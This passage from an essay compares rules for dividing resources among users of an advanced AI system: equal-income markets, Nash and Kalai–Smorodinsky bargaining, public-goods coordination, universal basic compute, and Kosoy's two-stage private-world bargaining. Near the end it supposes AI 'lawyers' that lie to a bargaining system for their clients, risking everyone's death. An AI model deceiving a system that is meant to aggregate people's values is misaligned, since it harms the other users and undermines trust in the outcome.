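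The proof is short when each unit has a fixed value. Let vᵢⱼ be the value of a unit of resource j to user i, and uᵢ that user's total utility. Maximizing the product of the utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Giving user i a little more of resource j raises this sum at the rate vᵢⱼ / uᵢ. At the maximum, all users who receive some of resource j must have the same rate, because otherwise moving a little from one to another would raise the sum. This common rate, pⱼ, serves as the resource's price. For the same reason, users who receive none of resource j have rates no higher than pⱼ.

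It follows that vᵢⱼ / pⱼ equals uᵢ for every resource that user i receives and is no higher for any other resource. Each user therefore gets only the resources that offer them the most value per unit of currency. User i pays pⱼ = vᵢⱼ / uᵢ for each unit of resource j they receive, so their total spending is uᵢ / uᵢ = 1. Since this holds for every user, their incomes are equal.

The two rules can differ outside this class. When Alice and Bob divided 100 units and Bob could use only 20, the Nash solution gave Alice 80. Equal ownership gives them 50 each, and Alice has nothing to trade for the 30 units Bob can't use. If Bob can use every unit but is more cautious than Alice, the Nash solution gives him the smaller share, while equal ownership leaves him with 50 units. When goods carry no risk, market demand depends only on how users rank the bundles, so users don't lose resources just for being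 cautious.

### Nearby and distant resources

Trade is most valuable when users want different things. Suppose Nora mostly wants an ordinary good life near Earth, with friends, children and weekend parties. Felix wants to maximize the total wellbeing in the universe and cares little about where it is. Nora values nearby resources 100 times as much as distant ones, and Felix values distant resources 100 times as much as nearby ones. If N and D are the fractions of nearby and distant resources that a user gets, their utilities are

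Nora: 100N + D

Felix: N + 100D

With half of each, Nora and Felix both have a utility of 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If Nora trades her distant half for Felix's nearby half, both have a utility of 100. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same result if the fallback is the equal split.

Stratified utopia extends this arrangement to a whole civilization. It divides space into shells around the Earth. The innermost shell resembles today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming, and the shells further out serve increasingly unusual ideals. Most people have both ordinary and unusual wishes, so one person can gain from both the inner and the outer shells. The inner shells contain only a tiny part of all resources, but people with ordinary wishes don't need much. People with cosmic ambitions tend to be patient, so they mind less that the outermost shells are billions of years away.

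Users who start with equal shares don't gain equally from trade if one taste is rarer than another. Suppose there are nine users like Nora and one like Felix, and each starts with a tenth of everything, which gives each a utility of 10.1. Demand for nearby resources pushes their price to nine times that of distant ones, so Felix can sell his tenth of the nearby resources and buy all the distant ones. His utility rises to 100, while each of the others' rises only to 11.1. If Felix is one user in a thousand, trade still brings him about 10 percent of the distant resources, and the other 999 gain nothing. Nobody envies him, however, since no one prefers his bundle to their own.

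Users can also exploit the rule by misstating their tastes. If Nora and Felix are the only users, Nora can claim that nearby resources are worth barely more than a hundredth as much to her as distant ones. Distant resources then cost almost 100 times as much as nearby ones. She gets all the nearby resources and about 49.5 percent of the distant ones, and her true utility rises from 100 to about 100.5. Felix's utility drops from 100 to about 50.5, which is what he had before they traded. In a market with many users of each type, one user's claims barely affect prices, so users have much less to gain by misstating their tastes.

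A deeper problem is that the example assumes Nora doesn't care what Felix does with his galaxies. Some people regard wild nature as an enormous source of suffering. Others would regard life in an environment fully managed by AI as a kind of torture, for themselves and everyone else. If each group finds the other's ideal world intolerable wherever it is, moving the worlds apart doesn't help.

Defenders of stratification reply that this depends on which values people actually hold. The people most troubled by suffering in nature usually care about its total amount and about the long-term future, so they should care much more about the distant resources and could leave the Earth to others. The reply is only partly convincing, because it covers what these people would do with their own galaxies but not what other owners would do with theirs. It also fails for someone who cannot accept any suffering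 on Earth, though such people seem rare. Contested holy sites are a more common difficulty. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it, and a galaxy would not adequately compensate either group.

Prices don't solve this problem either. Suppose Felix's use of the distant resources would reduce Nora's utility by 120 units if he controlled all of them, and by half as much if he controlled half. For simplicity, assume Nora has no use for distant resources. Without trade she has 50 − 60 = −10, and with trade she has 100 − 120 = −20, so she refuses. But if Nora is one of a billion owners, her refusal hardly reduces the harm. She would do better to sell her distant share and hope that others refuse.

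### Compromise between moral views

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought ask how much people with different moral views could achieve by trading. They are mainly concerned with whether the future will be nearly as good as it could be, rather than whether each person gets a fair share. They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is good, even with superintelligent advisers. They think it more realistic that a minority will aim at the right goals and bargain with everyone else.

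Their main example resembles the trade between Nora and Felix. Most people turn the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, and a smaller group of utilitarians gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then has a future close to the best it can imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could lead to this arrangement even if one group were much smaller than the other. But if the majority cares even slightly about distant resources, a very small minority can't offer enough to get all of them, as the calculation with 999 Noras shows.

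Some motives for trade may weaken as technology improves. Investors now trade partly because their expectations differ, and superintelligent advice could bring those expectations closer together. That would also remove the reason for bets like the one on the colour of the cake. People could still prefer different places or natural resources, differ in patience, or react differently to risks that nobody can eliminate, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Advanced AI could also make contracts more reliable and find profitable trades at very little cost.

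Sometimes users can share the same resources instead of dividing them. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

They expect much smaller gains between views that are linear in resources and do not discount the future. To someone with a linear view, twice the resources are always twice as good, so they never have enough. Each side is likely to have a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, and a compromise between two such ideas may be worth little to either. Close agreement may not help either. For example, Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably gain more from a trade with Claudia, who mainly cares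 about the environment.

According to Forethought, two owners with equal resources and linear goals can at most double what they each get by creating something that serves both. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for 100 different value systems, which probably doesn't exist in most cases. Nora and Felix nearly double what they get, but only because each has almost no use for what the other wants.

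This pessimism matters more if many people have linear goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very rich people soon satisfy any wish that needs only limited resources, so they tend to spend the rest of their wealth on wishes without a limit. These wishes can be selfish, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or ever more shrines to one's image. The date of an agreement therefore matters too, because a person might be content with a modest share today but insist on much more after becoming rich.

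Trade can also fail because a few people hold all the power or because a majority bans what only a minority values, and threats could destroy much of what trade would gain. Some views are so easy to satisfy that a tiny fraction of all resources would give their supporters a nearly perfect future. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend making sure that these views get that fraction, and this advice applies to any distribution rule. An equal share is usually far more than enough, provided that the supporters do not need to control what others do.

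### Goods that everyone values a little

A market also fails when an owner's choices benefit other people, and the possible losses are much larger. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but that none of them values enough to pay for alone. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962, writing that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did.

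In 2026, Forethought applied this idea to the distant future. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can use for a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or for a shared good, such as a civilization of flourishing people. Everyone values the private use of their own galaxy 1,000 times as much as one galaxy of the shared good, and no one cares about other people's private projects.

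If a galaxy spent on the shared good is worth 1 to each of the million owners, a galaxy used privately is worth 1,000 to its owner. If all the owners use their galaxies privately, each gets only 1,000. If they all fund the shared good, each gets 1,000,000. But an owner who keeps her galaxy while everyone else contributes gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, so she gains 999 by free-riding. Every owner has the same incentive, so without an agreement they all choose their private projects.

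The market and the Nash solution differ most in this case. The product of the utilities is highest when every galaxy goes to the shared good, but equal ownership followed by ordinary trade leaves every galaxy in private use, because nobody can withhold the shared good from those who don't pay. The Eisenberg–Gale result doesn't apply, because each owner now cares how the others use their galaxies.

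A second version has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. A person who spends x dollars on basic goods such as food and shelter and y dollars on private projects, in a world that spends g dollars on the shared good, has the utility

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

Each additional dollar spent on basic goods adds less utility than the last, while private projects and the shared good add a constant amount per dollar. Without coordination, a dollar adds more utility when spent on basic goods than on a private project until spending on basic goods (x) reaches $400. The shared good is never worth buying, because a private project adds 5 billion times as much utility per dollar. With coordination, everyone contributes an extra dollar at the same time, so the shared good receives $10 billion. This adds 0.05 to each person's utility, which is more than they would get by spending the dollar on a private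 project, or on basic goods once x exceeds $100.

| Ownership | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination redirects nearly all spending to the shared good, but in this version it less than doubles each person's utility, from 260 to 505. The gain depends on how the number of owners compares with the strength of their preference for private projects. With fewer than 5 billion owners, the shared good would get nothing even if they coordinated. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people prefer private projects by a few thousand or a few million to one, and somewhat plausible that they prefer them by a few billion to one.

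The owners might also agree on a less widely shared good. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on his own project at 1, on his nation at 0.01 and on all humanity at 0.0001. A coalition of 1 billion fellow nationalists makes his dollar worth 10 million to him, while a coalition of all 10 billion people makes it worth only 1 million, so he would join the nationalists. A coalition might also fund something that outsiders find worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

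### Paying for the shared good

Forethought favours taxation because a government can make everyone contribute. Some government would therefore have to survive even if advanced technology made most of its other work unnecessary. But some people would pay for goods they don't value, and a minority's favourite goods might get no funding. Social pressure can also discourage free-riding, but probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands.

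Voluntary contracts would avoid coercion. In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride on it, but a single refusal causes it to fail. If it requires 90 percent, each person can refuse to sign and hope that others will fill the quota.

Forethought calculated how often the contract succeeds if people decide independently and each signs with the same probability. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 percent as much as private spending, each person has about an 89.5 percent chance of signing, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.1 percent as much, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it 0.001 percent as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001 percent, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.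 These figures describe one equilibrium of the model, which also has an equilibrium where nobody signs.

Some contracts offer signers a small payment if too few people join, but people can still refuse to sign in the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Matching donations can help, but someone has to supply the matching money. The economists Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato proved in 2010 that no voluntary mechanism in a certain class can guarantee that everyone will contribute. Their proof covers only some single-round mechanisms, so Forethought leaves open whether people could solve the problem by watching each other's contributions over many rounds.

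People who can change their own values have another way to cheat. An owner who expects a contract could make herself stop caring about the shared good. She would then reject any deal offered to her, and the others would have to contribute without her. The organizer could announce in advance that the contract must include everyone who ever cared about the good, but owners might try to change themselves before the announcement.

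Another proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no enforcement. It assumes that the universe, or a multiverse, contains many agents who reason similarly but can never interact. Whether an agent funds the shared good or keeps her money, her choice is evidence that the others make the same one, so she can't expect to free-ride on them. This would work even if one person ruled the Earth, but only if that person accepted this way of making decisions and believed that enough distant agents reasoned similarly.

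An AI system could solve the problem more directly by setting aside some resources for shared goods before handing out equal shares, which amounts to a tax. But to decide how much to set aside, it would need to know what users value. If it took resources only from users who said they cared about the shared goods, they would have a reason to deny it. Taking resources from everyone would include users who want none of the shared goods.

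The case for coordination also depends on how people respond to the price of shared goods. Some people might spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods whatever the price. Coordination makes shared goods cheaper, but it wouldn't make these people spend more on them. Forethought thinks this describes much of today's behaviour, since people rarely give away a much larger part of their income when they learn that charities are more effective than they thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is 6 percent of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would bring in at a 5 percent return.

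With other preferences, equal ownership can reduce spending on the shared good. If each additional unit of private spending adds less utility, a single owner soon runs out of attractive private projects and turns to the shared good, while many small owners who don't coordinate still have private projects to fund. Coordination reverses this for some utility functions but not for all. For example, suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants exactly one for private use before spending anything on the shared good. A single owner keeps 1 unit and spends 999 on the shared good. If there are a hundred owners and each prefers a private unit to 100 units of the shared good, they keep 100 and spend 900, even with perfect coordination.

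In that last result, the shared good gets less because 99 more people get something they want. The result is a weak argument against equal ownership, since only someone whose sole aim is to fund the shared good would count it as a failure.

### Universal basic compute

The best-known proposal for equal shares of an AI system's capacity came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He had previously supported research on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) he argued for taxing companies and land to distribute part of the wealth that AI would create. In May 2024 he suggested a different approach on the *All-In* podcast. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he wondered whether the future would look "more like universal basic compute than universal basic income".

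Altman suggested, as a thought about the future, that everyone would get a slice of the computing capacity of GPT-7, a model that did not exist at the time. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. They would own part of the productivity of AI instead of getting dollars. Altman did not specify how large a slice would be.

Altman raised the idea again, more cautiously, in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, and suggested making AI as cheap as possible as an alternative. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) described the budget as part of a plan to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely.

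At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, Altman instead emphasized that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. According to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*, he warned that if computing capacity were scarce, either it would go to the rich or society would decide centrally how to use it, which he thought almost always goes badly. His answer was to "flood the market". But he has not clearly given up the earlier idea. *Lidé kvůli AI pracovat nepřestanou, naopak budou ještě víc zaneprázdněni*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports another interview in which he proposed free access to computing power instead of cash.

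Giving everyone an equal, tradable share of capacity would avoid both outcomes Altman warned about, because poor people would start with as much capacity as rich people and no authority would have to choose among uses. Making capacity abundant could replace equal shares only if people's wants have a limit. Someone who values each additional unit of capacity as much as the last would still buy all they could afford, however cheap it became.

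But universal basic compute is weaker than competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, because it equalizes only one resource. Users would still own different amounts of land, energy and money. A poor user might have to sell her slice to buy food, while a rich one could collect thousands of slices, so some users could not have afforded what others got. The resale value of a slice would also depend on the market. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reports Altman's claim that the cost of solving hard problems had fallen a thousandfold between early and recent models. A fixed amount of computing that lost value at that rate would be a poor replacement for an income.

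A reader's comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* compared the proposal to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes, since it would guarantee demand for a supplier's product. The comparison is fair if the slices work only on one company's models and that company can change the terms. Unlike the owner of a galaxy, the owner of a slice might then need the provider's permission to use it. Donating slices raises a separate problem, because most people value cancer research, Altman's example of a good cause, whether or not they pay for it. If donations were voluntary, each owner would have a reason to keep their slice and hope that others gave theirs.

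## A separate world for each user, reached by bargaining

Equal shares don't protect users from what others do with their shares. Kosoy's proposal from the 2021 discussion is meant to work even if some users want to run other people's lives. The AI system bargains on behalf of all its users, who are the people alive when it starts, and the fallback if bargaining fails is that everyone dies. Kosoy chose this fallback because she assumed that without an AI that serves people, the world would get one that kills them. (She also mentioned a different fallback, in which the system serves one user picked at random.) The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give every user an outcome at least as good as the fallback, which here is death.

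That guarantee is weak, but Kosoy expects a reasonable bargain to do much better. She thinks each user should end up at least as well off as they would in a private world that the AI builds to their wishes and isolates from other users as much as they want. She calls this a lower bound that is easy to imagine.

### What a private world could contain

The idea of a world for each person is older than Kosoy's proposal. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) splits the alignment of an AI with many people into three tasks: learning each person's values, combining them in a way that everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy considers combining values the hardest task, and probably impossible without sacrificing someone's interests, so he proposes skipping it. A superintelligent system would run a separate simulated universe for each user, realistic enough to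 pass for the original, and keep adjusting it to that user's values. Users could visit each other's universes. They could also share one, but it would suit each of them less well, and they would need the option of a "divorce".

Yampolskiy claims that this arrangement is better for everyone except those who want others to be served worse. He admits that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, or the physical world where the computers are. Some system would also have to divide physical resources among the universes, so the task he wanted to skip would still have to be done at that level. Kosoy keeps the bargaining, with the private world as the minimum acceptable result.

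In Kosoy's proposal, the AI can create any number of inhabitants for an owner's world, and people who agree on a common world can live in it together. Owners may not simulate other existing people without their consent. Dai doubted that isolation would suit people, since they spend so much of their lives competing for status. Created inhabitants partly address this, because they could let every owner have the highest status in a private world, which only a few people can have in a shared one. When Dai asked Kosoy what her own ideal world would be like, she tentatively included having a leading role in its events.

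Dai also worried that owners would create people of low status just to dominate them. Kosoy agreed that this could happen and would be bad, but still preferred it to extinction. Under her proposal, created people are not users, so their welfare counts only as far as some user cares about it.

The lower bound also does not specify how large each world should be, which matters a great deal to someone who always wants more but hardly at all to someone with modest wishes.

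### One person against a crowd

Kosoy prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to Nash's out of concern for people whom millions of others want to harm. She warned that the Nash solution would leave such a person better off than dead but perhaps worse off than in a private world.

Suppose Ruth wants to live as she pleases, and Hugo wants her to live by the rules of his religion. Ruth's utility is 10 if she lives as she pleases and 1 if she has to follow the rules. Hugo gets 4 from his own life, plus 6 if Ruth follows the rules. If everyone dies, both get 0. The system can hold a lottery in which Ruth has to follow the rules with probability p. Hugo's expected utility is then 4 + 6p, and Ruth's is 10 − 9p.

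The Nash solution maximizes the product of these two numbers. The product is highest when p is two ninths, which leaves Ruth with 8. If n users share Hugo's wish, his factor appears n times:

(4 + 6p)ⁿ × (10 − 9p)

Each additional user makes a high p more attractive. With 15 of them, p reaches 1 and Ruth has to follow the rules for certain.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum. Hugo and Ruth both have a maximum of 10, so 4 + 6p must equal 10 − 9p. Therefore p is 0.4, and each of them gets 6.4. Adding more users like Hugo doesn't change p, because they all get the same fraction as he does.

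| Users who share Hugo's wish | Ruth's utility, Nash | Ruth's utility, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Ruth's utility in a private world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 15 or more | 1 | 6.4 | 10 |

Kosoy described the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as essentially maximizing a minimum over all users. With more than two users, that description is closer to Imai's version of the rule, which avoids the waste described in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*. She expected the solution to give everyone at least the equivalent of a private world unless users' best possible results differed enormously. But Ruth gets only 6.4, instead of the 10 she would have in a private world, even though she and Hugo have the same best possible result. Hugo would have only 40 percent of his maximum in a private world, so the rule takes from Ruth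 and gives to Hugo until both have the same fraction of their maximums.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be worse for Ruth than the Nash solution if the crowd is divided. Suppose a thousand users each want her to follow a different set of rules, and she can follow only one set at a time. Equal fractions then reduce her utility to about 4, because she has to follow somebody's rules with a probability of two thirds, while each of the thousand gains only 0.004. The Nash solution would leave her with about 6. Kosoy's preference is therefore sound for a crowd that agrees on what it wants from its victim, but not for every crowd.

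The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores how many users share a goal, which protects Ruth but also has a drawback. Treutlein (2023) criticizes it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies how agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate without any contact. In his example, three agents share a surplus of one unit, and two of them have exactly the same goal. The rule gives half the surplus to the shared goal and half to the third agent's goal, as if only two agents were bargaining. The Nash solution would give the shared goal two thirds.

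Responding to a worry that people with odd moral views would make everyone else give up too much, Kosoy said that bargaining favours large groups over small ones. Treutlein's example suggests that this is true of the Nash solution but not always of the solution Kosoy prefers. Kosoy also didn't want majorities to have much more power, since most people might, for example, be disgusted by gay sex and want nobody to have it anywhere. She would rather accept things she disliked happening far away than let other people control her life.

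The Nash solution also has a property that Treutlein finds appealing and that would be useful to a system with millions of users. If the system fixes some users' results and the others bargain again over what remains, their results stay the same. The economist Terje Lensberg proved in 1988 that no other rule combines this property with efficiency, equal treatment and independence of scale.

### Bargaining in two stages

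Dai asked why bargaining would protect a person whom a large bloc wanted to punish, if only that person and a few others objected. In reply, Kosoy proposed a procedure that works with either bargaining rule. It relies on a distinction between private preferences, which concern only what happens to oneself, and nosy preferences, which concern what happens to others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, draws this distinction. Kosoy's procedure first removes certain nosy preferences, using a mathematical step she called a "denosing operator", and lets them back in later.

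Let xᵢ be everything that user i experiences, x₋ᵢ the experiences of all the other users, and y everything else that users care about but cannot observe directly. User i's real utility function uᵢ may depend on all three. The operator Dᵢ replaces it with

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

Here x′ stands for any combination of experiences that the other users could have. User i judges an outcome by her own experiences and by y, and imagines that everyone else's experiences are exactly as she would like them to be. The modified utility therefore doesn't depend on what the others actually experience.

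The procedure then has two stages:

1. The system bargains with the modified utilities, using everyone's death as the fallback. The result is an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, called μ₀.
2. The system calculates each user's real expected utility under μ₀. These numbers become the new fallback, and the system bargains again with the real utilities. The result is the final outcome, μ₁.

User i's fallback in the second stage is the expected value of uᵢ under μ₀. No user can end up below their fallback, so the others can change what the first stage secures for someone only by offering that person something at least as good.

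For Ruth and Hugo, suppose that Hugo cares about Ruth's conduct only while he is alive. The modified utilities are then as follows.

| Outcome | Hugo, real | Ruth, real | Hugo, modified | Ruth, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth lives as she pleases | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ruth follows Hugo's rules | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

In the first stage, Hugo imagines that Ruth follows his rules whether she does or not, so he gets 10 either way. Ruth's utility doesn't change, since she never cared how Hugo lived. Letting her live as she pleases gives both of them their maximum, so any efficient bargaining rule selects it. The fallback for the second stage is therefore 4 for Hugo and 10 for Ruth. Ruth already has all she can get, and Hugo can gain only at her expense, so the outcome stays the same, as it would with 15 or 15 million users like Hugo.

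Hugo may feel cheated. He cares more about Ruth's conduct than about his own life, and the procedure gives him 4 when a single round of bargaining would have given him at least 5.3. The procedure treats a person's claim over her own experiences as stronger than anyone else's wishes about them, however intense. The best defence of the procedure is that it gives Hugo the same protection against people who would like to control him.

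The second stage matters more when both sides have something to trade. Suppose instead that Hugo has no interest in Ruth's religion but hates the gambling in her world, while Ruth hates the bullfights in his. Each would lose 1 by giving up their own pastime and gain 3 if the other gave up theirs. In the first stage, each imagines a neighbour without vices, so both pastimes survive. In the second stage, both give up their pastimes, and each gains a net 2. Kosoy expected many exchanges like this, in which two users each give up something in their private worlds that they hardly need and others find hard to bear.

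### Liberty as a starting point for trade

The two stages also offer a way to deal with a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences if it must give each person control over at least one personal matter and also respect every unanimous preference. In the standard example, which Stanford retells, Prude and Lewd disagree about who should read a book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each decides about their own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

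Kosoy's operator needs a utility for every combination of experiences, so suppose that it is also possible for both to read the book. Lewd would like that outcome most and Prude would like it least. In the first stage, Prude imagines that Lewd doesn't read the book, and prefers not to read it himself. Lewd imagines that Prude does read it, and prefers to read it too. The bargain therefore lets Lewd read the book and Prude ignore it. In the second stage, they can agree that Prude will read it and Lewd won't, because both prefer that. Personal liberty determines the fallback, and people may then trade that liberty away. Sen's theorem still holds, since the final outcome can override a choice that each would have made alone, but only if both agree.

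The first stage also disregards many nosy preferences that most people would want to keep. Stanford includes among these the wish that nobody see instructions for building bombs and the wish that others be treated fairly. In the first stage, a woman who wants nobody to be lonely imagines that nobody is. If a man's private world makes him miserable in a way he accepts, her concern for him counts only in the second stage, when she may have to offer him something in return for changing it.

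Some conflicts survive the first stage because they concern y. If one user wants a distant galaxy to remain a wilderness and another wants to fill it with cities, neither can settle the disagreement by imagining a different galaxy. The experiences of people whom the AI creates would presumably also belong to y, since those people are not users. Someone who objects to suffering in another user's world could then oppose it from the beginning, as long as the victims were created people.

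Competition for resources also remains. If Alice and Bob have to divide 100 units between their private worlds, the first stage is their original problem, and each bargaining rule divides the units as before. Graham argues in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that one can't justify excluding nosy preferences without appealing to the consequences of acting on them, and that any other preference shares some of the features that make nosy ones objectionable. For instance, a wish for a very large private world is not nosy in Stanford's sense, but it can harm other users more than disapproval would. Kosoy's procedure accounts for this harm, because users bargain over resources in both stages. But its protection of each user's own life is limited by the share of resources that user gets in the first stage.

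### How much value private worlds might waste

Dai's main objection was that private worlds could be a disaster by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian wants as much total wellbeing as possible, and would fill the universe with whatever minds produce the most of it. Dai guessed, without having thought about it much, that the value of private worlds would be about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between that ideal and a future that a misaligned AI fills with something worthless, such as paperclips. If the worthless future had a value of 1 and the ideal had a value of 10²⁰, private worlds would have a value of 10¹⁰, one ten-billionth of the ideal. A utilitarian would find this almost as disappointing as the paperclips.

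Kosoy replied that she was not a utilitarian and hardly anyone was. She said a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loved, because it could use their atoms for happier minds. She wanted a solution that she, most people and the key stakeholders could accept, that left as few mutual gains unused as possible, and that people could easily coordinate on. By "accept" she meant that the result would be much better than a world turned into paperclips, and that nobody would have a reason to start a race or a war to get something better. Critch also wanted shared systems to persuade rivals not to race, but Kosoy made removing the reason to race part of the definition of success.

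Dai was not a committed utilitarian either. He didn't know what his values should be, and he wanted the future to be good by whatever standards he might reach after long reflection. He preferred an AI that would help people think about philosophy before anything became final. Kosoy believes that people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral debate mostly changes which values they pretend to have. She argued that if most people did turn out to be utilitarians, bargaining would produce a universe that utilitarians liked. Dai asked what would happen if she turned out to be a utilitarian and most people didn't.

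Another participant suggested that people might start in private worlds and gradually move towards the utilitarian ideal, as long as they could still change their minds. Dai was skeptical, because many people who ask an AI to make them more moral might mean they want fewer doubts about what they already believe.

The size of the loss depends on what the other users want, so the lower bound can be misleading. Suppose 999 users want only comfortable private worlds, which together need 1 percent of all resources, while one utilitarian can use everything. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, every user gets about 99 percent of their maximum, so the utilitarian gets about 99 percent of the resources. But if the other 999 also want as much as they can get, she gets only a thousandth of them. Kosoy expects most people to care little about anything far from their own lives, which supports the first case. Moorhouse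 and MacAskill observe that very rich people turn to wishes without a limit, which supports the second.

### Users who prefer everyone's death

If the fallback in bargaining is everyone's death, a single user among eight billion could cause that outcome. Suppose this user sincerely believes that a world without people would be better than any world with them. Every outcome in which people survive is then worse for this user than the fallback. Since the rules never leave anyone worse off than under the fallback, the only outcome left is that everyone dies.

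Kosoy acknowledged that if everyone on Earth were a user, the system might have to filter out some people with extreme preferences. Joe Collman thought this was nearly certain and asked what rule would determine whom to exclude. The system could exclude everyone who would make agreement impossible, but there may be more than one way to choose those people. For example, if two users want incompatible things and each would rather die than give in, excluding either of them makes agreement possible.

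Collman also doubted that such views come only from people who haven't thought carefully. Someone can reason their way to the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and he expected most people who hold it to be fairly intelligent. He thought creative people were more likely to arrive at unusual moral views. Better information or longer reflection might therefore increase the number of difficult users.

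The two-stage procedure makes filtering less necessary. In the first stage, a user who wants nobody to exist can imagine that the other users have no experiences at all. In the second stage, the fallback is no longer everyone's death but the result of the first stage, so she can't use her preference for extinction to block an agreement. But she may also object to the people whom the AI creates, and if their lives belong to y, the operator doesn't remove that objection. For users like her, Kosoy suggested "amplified denosing", in which the user also imagines that y is ideal:

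(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y′) over all possible x′ and y′

In the first stage, the user then bargains only about her own experiences. This is milder than excluding her, because she still gets a private world and takes part in the second stage with her real preferences.

The system can't treat everyone this way. As Collman noted, if all users imagined that y was ideal, nobody would care which y the first stage selected. So someone has to decide whose views about the wider world count in full. Collman considered applying the stronger operator to anyone who is too willing to let the bargaining fail, but this could include altruists who worry about futures with enormous suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, if they would truly prefer extinction. She thought there were few of them.

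Even if she is right about their number, the decision gives whoever designs the filter a great deal of power. The filter would stop a fanatic from holding everyone hostage, but it would also reduce the influence of someone with an unusually strict conscience. It would also encourage users to hide their real views, since anyone who admitted to preferring extinction would lose some influence over the future.

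### False reports and AI lawyers

All of this assumes that the system knows each user's real utility function. Kosoy accepted that users would have reasons to misreport it, and the two-stage procedure gives them another. Suppose Hugo finds bullfights a little dull. If he admits it, his world has none, so he has nothing to offer in return for an end to Ruth's gambling. If he claims to love them, the first stage includes them in his world and the second stage lets him trade them away. Lying leaves him 3 better off than honesty would, and leaves Ruth 1 worse off.

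Kosoy's first suggestion was to assign each user a virtual "AI lawyer", which would give the bargaining system whatever input was best for its client. Users would have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skilled strategists would have no advantage over other users. Kosoy admitted that the result would differ from the ideal bargain, since it would depend on what the lawyers claimed.

Dai argued that the lawyers would lie for their clients, and that the lies could be fatal. Suppose two users divide 100 units, value every unit equally and prefer any share to death. If both lawyers are honest, each user gets 50. If one lawyer claimed that any share below 40 units would be worse than death for her client, both bargaining rules would give the client those 40 units plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 in total. But if both lawyers claimed a minimum of 60, no division could satisfy them, and the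 system would conclude that no agreement was possible.

Each lawyer therefore has to weigh a larger share against a higher risk that everyone dies. Dai concluded that they would accept some risk, so the probability of death could not be zero. He compared this to an AI race, in which each side seeks its own advantage and ignores part of the danger to everyone else. His conclusion is strongest if the lawyers are uncertain about each other's claims. Two lawyers who could predict each other perfectly might both claim a minimum of 50 and run no risk, although they might equally settle on 70 and 30. With billions of clients, lawyers seem unlikely to predict each other that precisely.

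The designers might not let everyone die if the bargaining failed. But Dai pointed out that if the lawyers knew the penalty was milder, they would bargain more boldly and would be more likely to fail.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a satisfactory solution and listed several others:

- A less powerful AI could help to make digital copies of users' minds, and the main system could learn their values by inspecting the copies.
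- A less powerful AI could provide perfect lie detectors. Kosoy wondered whether these would also detect self-deception.
- The system could learn from data about people's behaviour from before they had any reason to deceive it, if there is enough of it.
- The designers could build in assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.
- Someone might invent a mechanism that makes honesty the best policy.

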